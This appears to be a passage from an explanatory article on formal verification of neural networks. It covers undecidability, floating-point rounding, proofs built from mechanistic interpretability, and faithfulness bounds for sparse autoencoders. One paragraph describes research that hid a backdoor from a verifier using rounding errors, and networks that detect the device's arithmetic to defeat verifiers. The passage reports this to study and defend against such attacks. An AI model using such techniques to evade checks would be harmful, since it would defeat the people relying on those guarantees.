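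| Transformer encoder | hardmax | exact, or growing with log of length | unlimited | undecidable |
| Transformer encoder | any computable kind | any | limited | decidable |
| Transformer encoder | softmax or hardmax | fixed | unlimited | decidable |
| C-RASP program | counting | exact whole numbers | unlimited | undecidable |
| Chain of thought | softmax with scaled scores | grows with running time | unlimited | Turing-complete |
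| Chain of thought with rounding | softmax | grows extremely slowly | limited by network size | simulates any program within the limit |

### Sigmoid and tanh

An algorithm can settle any single-pass query about a ReLU network, because the problem is NP-complete. Exact verification is harder with smooth activation functions, even for a network without a loop, because functions such as the sigmoid, $\sigma(z) = e^z/(1+e^z)$, and tanh bring exponentials into the formula. Tarski's algorithm handles statements about real numbers built from addition and multiplication, but it is unknown whether any algorithm can also handle exponentials, a question called Tarski's exponential function problem. In 1996, Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie proved that such an algorithm exists if Schanuel's conjecture, an open problem in number theory, is true.

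An algorithm for Tarski's problem would settle every contract on a sigmoid or tanh network. Bollig also presents a proof by Omri Isac and colleagues of a converse. It uses networks with ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and a fourth function, $\eta$, which is zero for negative numbers and $\ln(1+z)$ otherwise. For $0 < r < 1$, their inverses and values combine into a logarithm:

$$\sigma^{-1}(r) - 2\tanh^{-1}(r) + \eta(r) = \ln r$$

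Exponentials can be defined using logarithms, and so can multiplication, by adding logarithms. An algorithm that decides all specifications of such networks would therefore solve Tarski's problem. But the proof relies on the function $\eta$ and on specifications that can nest "for all" and "there exists" in any order, so it does not show that checking an ordinary contract on a tanh network is equally hard.

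For many ordinary specifications, the only difficult case is when the network's worst-case output exactly equals the allowed limit. Suppose the inputs lie in a closed, bounded region and the output must be at most 0.5. If the true maximum is 0.49, splitting the region finely enough will prove that the network meets the specification, and if it is 0.51, a fine enough search will find a violation. If the maximum is exactly 0.5, approximation alone may never settle the question.

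### Real machines have finitely many states

A computer can't store the exact numbers that the undecidability proof for recurrent networks requires. In the two-state example, each letter adds a binary digit to $p$. With ordinary 32-bit floating-point numbers, $p$ rounds up to 1 after 25 ones in a row and stays there if more ones follow, so the network can't distinguish 25 ones from 26.

A network that stores its state in a fixed number of bits and reads letters from a finite alphabet is a finite automaton, so an algorithm can in principle list every state the network can reach and check the specification in each. But a state made of eight 32-bit values has $2^{256}$ possible combinations, about $10^{77}$, and checking them all at a billion per second would take more than $10^{60}$ years.

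Exact reasoning about finite precision can be harder than reasoning about real numbers. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić proved in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (2021) that checking the bit-exact behaviour of a single-pass quantized network is PSPACE-hard when the specification can also refer to individual bits. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, including all of NP. So most verifiers treat the network as if it computed with real numbers.

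### When a proof about real numbers fails on the device

A proof over the real numbers can be correct and still not hold for the deployed network. Consider

$$y = \text{ReLU}(x + 100{,}000{,}000) - 100{,}000{,}000$$

for $x$ between 0 and 1. Over the real numbers, $y = x$, so the contract "if $x$ is at least 0.5, $y$ is at least 0.4" is true. But near 100 million, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are 8 apart. The sum rounds back to 100 million and $y$ is always 0. The same network meets the contract with 64-bit numbers.

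Rounding can break a loop invariant after many correct steps. Suppose a recurrent network checks brackets with the counter $d$ from earlier, which equals openings minus closings. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, the counter stops at 16,777,216, because adding 1 to that number rounds back down. The network therefore accepts a word with 16,777,217 opening brackets followed by 16,777,216 closing ones.

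Researchers have exploited this gap in practice. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori and colleagues (2021) used rounding errors to hide a backdoor in a network from the verifier. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2021) found inputs that contradict a complete verifier's robustness results for an already trained network.

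A verifier can round its bounds outward so that they always contain the exact real output. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, argue that this doesn't guarantee anything about the output a device computes. They built networks that detect the order or precision of the device's operations and change their behaviour accordingly, and every verifier they tested was vulnerable. Graphics processors may add the same numbers in different orders, which can change the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, but subtracting 100 million from itself and then adding 1 gives 1.

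One remedy is to bound the rounding error of each step for every order of operations the hardware might use, and include that bound in the over-approximation. This works best for invariants with a margin. In the vehicle example, a state between −1 and 1 moves to at most 0.62 from the centre, so the invariant still holds with a rounding error of up to 0.38 per step. The averaging invariant for Mamba has no such margin, because if the old state and the new value both equal the limit $M$, rounding may push their average slightly above it. Another option is to deploy a network that computes with integers, whose sums don't depend on the order of addition unless they overflow.

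### Ordinary programs have the same problem

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it stops. Program verification developed despite this, because programmers need proofs only about the programs they write. LORIS, for example, solved nearly all of its test programs. Equivalence of C-RASP programs is also undecidable, but Kind2 completed most of the equivalence proofs that Jiang and colleagues needed.

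Ordinary programs, like neural networks, can have a huge number of states. A program with eight 32-bit variables has up to $2^{256}$, but an invariant such as $5x + 3y = 300$ covers all the relevant ones without listing them.

The networks in the undecidability proofs are also unusual, because their weights encode another problem digit by digit. There is no particular reason to expect training to produce such weights. Verifiers often fail on decidable questions too, and undecidability can't explain those failures. For example, RnnVerify left about a third of its queries unsettled, although a complete verifier could in principle have settled each one by unrolling the network.

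## Why do trained networks resist proofs that programs allow?

A verified program nearly always has an author who could explain why it works, and the proof reuses that explanation. Training a network produces weights that work but no explanation for a proof to reuse.

### A running maximum in a program and in a network

In a program, one line keeps track of the largest number so far: `m = max(m, x)`. A trained network can do the same job in a form that is much harder to recognise. An example comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. One of the networks that ARC studied is recurrent, with 16 hidden neurons and 432 parameters. It reads ten random numbers and outputs the position of the second largest, which it gets right 95.3% of the time. After rescaling the neurons, ARC's researchers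 found that two of them approximately follow

$$p_{t+1} = \text{ReLU}(p_t + q_t), \qquad q_{t+1} = \text{ReLU}(x_t - p_t - q_t)$$

For the inputs 3, 5 and 2, the pair $(p, q)$ goes through (0, 3), (3, 2) and (5, 0). The sum of the two neurons is always the maximum so far, though neither neuron equals it at every step. The inductive invariant is therefore $p + q = M$, where $M$ is the larger of zero and the largest input so far. It holds at the start because both neurons are zero. A step with input $x$ changes $p$ to $M$ and $q$ to $\max(x - M, 0)$, and these add up to the larger of $x$ and $M$, which is the new value of $M$.

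This proof is as short as any in program verification, but it was much harder to find. A program's variables have names, and a name like `opens` or `m` suggests what the invariant should mention. Here someone had to notice that the sum of two of the 16 neurons was meaningful. Without names, it is still easy to propose weak invariants, such as a range for each neuron, but hard to find one strong enough for sufficiency.

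Programs also have modules, which make preservation easier. A verifier can prove once that `max` returns the larger of two numbers and then rely on that contract wherever the function appears. In the network, the other 14 neurons also feed into these two through small but nonzero weights. If each of those weights were 0.01 and each of the 14 neurons could reach 5, together they could add 0.7 to either of the two in a single step. The preservation proof therefore has to cover all 16 neurons together. Engineers also lacked a standard way to write a contract for the middle of a network because, as Cordeiro and colleagues noted in 2025, there was no way to refer to hidden neurons in the usual query language.

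Many program variables are whole numbers, so an equation such as $5x + 3y = 300$ either holds exactly or fails. Learned weights only come close to round values. If both weights into the first neuron were 1.01 instead of 1, the sum after an input of 5 and nine zeros would be 5.47, and it would keep growing by 1% per step. The equation would no longer be preserved, so the proof would need a weaker invariant that limits how far the sum can drift. Termination proofs have a similar problem, because a measure that takes real values must also decrease by some minimum amount at each step.

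Finally, a program's author knows why its loop works, including why the final state implies the postcondition. In a trained network, there may be no such reason. This network is wrong on 4.7% of random inputs, so the contract "the answer is always right" is false and no invariant can prove it. When a proof attempt exposes a bug in a program, the author fixes it and tries again, but nobody knows which of the network's 432 weights to change. Initiation is usually the only obligation that is as easy to prove as it is for a program, because the state starts at a known value.

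One response is to prove a weaker contract, that the network is right on at least a certain share of its inputs.

### An explanation as a proof

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out from a network's weights which algorithm it runs. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, made the first careful test of whether such an explanation can replace the understanding that a program's author would have. They trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random seed, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each network had a single attention layer and no feed-forward layers. The networks were right on an average of 99.92% of all possible inputs.

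The networks give more attention to larger numbers and copy what they attend to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its share of attention by about 3.4 relative to the others. The 50 therefore gets 53% of the attention when the inputs are 50, 49, 49 and 49, and 80% when they are 50, 48, 48 and 48.

Each proof has two parts. The first is a theorem that, for every network of this design, a certain calculation on the weights never returns more than the network's true accuracy. The second is a record of that calculation for one network. The explanation only helps to choose the calculation, so a wrong explanation can make the bound useless but not false. Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation.

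The brute-force proof finds the network's exact accuracy by running it on all $64^4 = 16{,}777{,}216$ sequences. This takes an estimated $2^{47}$ operations, or about 140 trillion.

A shorter proof uses the structure of attention. Take the sequence 12, 50, 31, 7 and some wrong answer. Attention computes a weighted average, and multiplying through by the total weight turns the wrong answer's lead over 50 into a sum with one term per number. Let $A$ be the terms for 50 and for the final 7, and let $u$ and $v$ be the terms for 12 and 31. The wrong answer wins only if $A + u + v$ is positive. But

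$$A + u + v = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(A + 2u) + (A + 2v)\big]$$

and the two expressions on the right belong to the sequences 12, 50, 12, 7 and 31, 50, 31, 7. If the network gets both of those right, it also gets the original right. A number's position has a small effect too, and the proof allows for it by assuming the worst order.

It is therefore enough to check sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. Ignoring order, there are 178,816 of them, 94 times fewer than before. The proof also multiplies the weight matrices together once, in advance, so each case needs only a few more operations. The total is about $2^{25}$ (34 million) operations, roughly four million times fewer than brute force. The proof establishes an average accuracy of 95.3%. The networks' actual average is 4.6 percentage points higher because they also get some sequences right that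 the proof can't confirm.

The other 100 of the 102 proof strategies are shorter still, at least for large vocabularies. They don't go through every combination of three numbers and instead assume the worst about one of them. These are some of the results:

| Proof | Operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Every sequence | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% |
| Sequences with at most three different numbers | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
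| Pairs of numbers, worst case for the third | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| The same, adding worst cases separately | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |
| Attention reduced to its main pattern | $2^{22}$ | 67.5% |
| The same, with a cheaper bound on the remainder | $2^{21}$ | 31.6% |

The fall from 70.2% to 34.9% comes from a single step. Suppose a score is the sum of two parts that both depend on $y$, which is 0 or 1. The first part is $10y$, and the second is $-10y$ plus either 0 or 0.1, so the sum is never below 0. A proof that minimises the parts separately uses $y = 0$ for the first and $y = 1$ for the second, which gives a lower bound of −10. If the proof first subtracts the second part's average for each $y$ and adds it to the first part, the minima are 0.05 and −0.05, and the bound is exactly 0. This step only helps someone who already knows that the second part depends mostly on $y$, which is the kind of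 fact an explanation provides.

Better explanations also gave better bounds at the same proof length. Some of the short proofs treat attention as a single pattern, in which larger numbers get more attention. The closer a network's weights were to this pattern, the more accuracy the proofs established, although even in the clearest case closeness accounted for only 41% of the variation between networks. Gross and colleagues couldn't substantially shorten the part of the proof about copying, and they suspect this is because they don't understand how the network copies.

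### Why small errors add up

The main pattern in the attention scores is about 620 times stronger than the next one, so leaving out everything else changes very little. The scores are the product of several weight matrices. When Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately to shorten the proof, the provable error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, and the accuracy bound became trivial.

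A simple sum illustrates the cause. Suppose a neuron adds up 1,000 errors of size 0.01 with random signs. They mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 0.3. A proof has to allow for all of them having the same sign, which would make the total 10, about 32 times as large. If a proof overestimates by that factor at each of ten layers, its final bound is about $10^{15}$ times too large.

Computing exactly how the errors combine would recover the loss, but the proof would no longer be short. A program's author could explain why the errors don't line up. Gross and colleagues suspect that a network often has no short explanation, and that its errors cancel only because they have no structure. The bounds on a Mamba block that were at least 300,000 times too loose had the same problem, since they were computed by assuming the worst case separately at each stage.

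### Larger groups, smaller networks

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) tried the method on a task with more mathematical structure. A network with one hidden layer receives two of the 120 possible rearrangements of five objects and must output the rearrangement that results from doing one after the other. Two earlier groups of researchers had studied such networks and come to different conclusions about the algorithm the networks use.

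Wu and colleagues found a third description that keeps what was right in the other two. If this description were exact, the network would treat all 14,400 input pairs alike, so a single run would show whether it is right on all of them. Their verifier uses the real network to build an idealised one that fits the description exactly, and computes how far the right answer leads in it. It then computes a faithfulness bound, which limits how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones. If the right answer leads by 10 and the difference can reduce that lead by at most 8, the real network is right on that pair.

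Wu and colleagues ran the verifier on 100 networks. It proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of them, in about a third of the time brute force takes (0.75 seconds against 2.20). It proved nothing for roughly half. On inspection, many of those networks deviated from the description, for instance because they lacked some of the expected neurons. Wu and colleagues also turned the more recent of the two earlier explanations into a proof, which gave a bound of 0% for every network. They caution that although a tight bound is strong evidence for an explanation, a useless one may only mean that the explanation was translated clumsily into a proof.

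Both studies needed people to write a new proof for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) looks for a way to generate the proof from a crosscoder, a second network trained to describe a model's internal vectors at many layers with one list of features. If $\varepsilon_l$ is the largest possible gap between the model and this description at layer $l$, then

$$\varepsilon_l \le K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + \eta_l$$

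where $K_l$ is the most that the layer can stretch a distance and $\eta_l$ is the new error at that layer. With $\eta = 0.1$ everywhere and no error at the start, ten layers with $K = 1$ give a gap of 1, while ten layers with $K = 2$ give 102.

Much of the new error arises because a neuron responds to several features at once. Penalizing this during the crosscoder's training raised the strongest feature's average share of a neuron's input from 30% to 60%, with almost no loss in the accuracy of the crosscoder's description. The tests used a 33-million-parameter language model that writes children's stories. The resulting bounds are useful for a single feed-forward layer but still too loose to prove anything about the whole model.

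ARC instead studied networks small enough that one might expect to understand them completely. The largest one its researchers believe they more or less understand has 32 parameters. In the 432-parameter network, they identified the roles of five neurons, including the pair that tracks the maximum. Most of the remaining 11 have denser connections, and ARC did not work out how far off the approximations could be. Its researchers used what they had learned to build a network for the same task by hand, which has 22 neurons instead of 16 and is right 99% of the time.

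### Faithfulness bounds for a language model's layers

Most interpretation of real language models relies on a surrogate, which Ladner and Althoff (2026) call an interpretable replacement network in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*. One kind, the sparse autoencoder, rewrites the vector that a model holds for one token between two layers as a combination of a few active features out of many thousands. Another kind, the transcoder, imitates a feed-forward layer. People label the features ("mold growth", "cultural practices") and read the labels as a description of what the model is doing, which is justified only if the surrogate is faithful to the model.

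Ladner and Althoff turn this into a contract. A sparse autoencoder $R$ is $\delta$-equivalent to the model on a set $\mathcal{H}$ of internal vectors if

$$\forall h \in \mathcal{H}:\; \|h - R(h)\|_\infty \le \delta$$

which means that no coordinate differs by more than $\delta$. For a transcoder, the comparison is with the feed-forward layer's output. An ordinary network verifier can check this by running the two computations side by side. The set $\mathcal{H}$ is a box around the vectors that a sentence and its paraphrases produce. A search finds the smallest $\delta$ that the verifier can prove, and a gradient attack shows how large the difference really gets, so the best possible $\delta$ lies between the two.

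For GPT-2, a language model from 2019 with 124 million parameters, the sparse autoencoder at layer 1 typically stayed within 1 of the model. The gap widened in later layers, so much that Ladner and Althoff think the features there may no longer mean much. The verifier didn't cause this widening, because the differences found by attack also grew. The same trend appeared in four newer models with one to three billion parameters.

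They then retrained GPT-2's autoencoder for layer 6 with verification-aware training, which penalises the size of the set of possible errors that a verifier computes. This lowered the provable $\delta$ by about 90%. The remaining gap is still large. The median was about 50, although the paraphrases of a typical sentence move each coordinate by at most 0.69. The gain also depends on the size of the box. With boxes of fixed radius, the median provable $\delta$ was:

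| Radius of the box | Original autoencoder | After verification-aware training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11 | 30 |
| 0.05 | 68 | 40 |
| 0.1 | 320 | 95 |

Training made the bound worse in the smallest box. The retrained autoencoder reconstructs ordinary sentences less accurately, and with so little variation to guard against, that loss outweighs the gain in robustness.

The features themselves remain fragile. Of the 20 strongest features for a sentence, only two or three provably stay in the top 20 throughout the box. Ladner and Althoff attribute this mainly to GPT-2, whose next-word prediction changes for 21% of paraphrases that replace a single word with a synonym. Another possible reason is that the box contains many vectors that no paraphrase produces. In their leading example, a sentence asks how someone could culture a sample, and an attack searches the box and finds a vector for which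 the biology-related features drop out of the top eight. The paper doesn't show that any wording of the sentence produces that vector.

Each of these proofs covers one layer and a box built from sampled paraphrases. They don't show that every paraphrase reaches layer 6 inside that box. Ladner and Althoff acknowledge that verifiers don't yet scale to the full model. They plan to give every block of layers its own contract, with a box of allowed inputs and a box of possible outputs, and to show that each output box fits inside the next block's input box. That would supply the modules that a trained network lacks. At layer 6, the boxes they can handle now are about five times too small.

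Even if the plan succeeds, it will prove that the features describe the model's computation, but not that the model meets a specification of its own. A faithful surrogate may also lack a feature for the behaviour an auditor is looking for.

### What each way out gives up

**Training for verifiability** can make verification much faster. CORA verified the navigation controller in 2.3 seconds instead of 412 after such training. But it reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs, as the table above shows for small boxes. The proof also applies only to the retrained network. This is harmless for a surrogate, because the language model stays the same. Retraining the language model would change the behaviour that people wanted a guarantee about, and someone would have to check that the model is still useful.

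Constraining the architecture can make a network easier to verify. In Mamba, the averaging rule supplies an invariant without any search. Simpler activation functions also help. Ladner and Althoff got looser bounds for autoencoders that keep only the strongest features, because small changes to the input can alter which features those are. For almost all of the 131,072 features in one such autoencoder, the verifier could not decide whether heavy paraphrasing would switch the feature on or off. Such constraints rule out the models already in use, and may meet only one of the obligations. Mamba's invariant keeps the state bounded but falls far short of showing that the output is right.

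Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case bounds with estimates of what typically happens, and ARC's research follows this approach. For its 10-parameter network, which picks the smaller of two numbers, ARC calculated from the weights how far the network's decision boundary deviates from the correct one. The deviation is about one part in $2^{11}$, which implies an error rate of 1 in $2\pi \cdot 2^{11}$, or about 1 in 13,000. The measured rate, which takes tens of thousands of random inputs to obtain, is very close to this. For the 432-parameter network, ARC has no estimate from the weights that is as accurate as random testing with the same amount of computation, and it would regard one as a major breakthrough.

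An estimate of this kind doesn't come with a guarantee that holds for every input. In the example with 1,000 small errors, it would predict a total of about 0.3, which would be badly wrong for an input on which the errors add up instead of canceling. It also can't replace a preservation proof.

**One option is to verify a small component around the network.** For the vehicle whose distance from the centre of its lane follows $x_{t+1} = 1.1\,x_t + u_t$, a few lines of ordinary code can replace the network's output $u$ with the nearest value between $-1 - 1.1x$ and $1 - 1.1x$. The next position is then between −1 and 1 whatever the network outputs, so $|x| \le 1$ is an inductive invariant, and the proof does not depend on the weights.

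This gives up any guarantee that the network does its job. If a network always outputs 0, its output at $x = 1$ is changed to −0.1, and the vehicle stays safely at the edge of the lane forever, never coming within 0.1 of the centre. Proving that the vehicle gets that close would again require a contract on the network.

A contract on the network then has to connect to the rest of the program, a difficulty that Cordeiro and colleagues call the embedding gap. The program deals with distances and vehicles but the network deals with vectors, so the code that converts between them needs its own proof. If that code passes centimetres to a network that expects metres, the vehicle can miss the centre even if the network's contract is true. The neural network specification language Vehicle addresses part of this by letting engineers use a proved contract on a network inside a larger proof in the proof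 assistant Agda.

The component also has to recognise a bad output. This is simple when the output is a position in a lane, but nobody can write a test for whether a photograph shows a dog.
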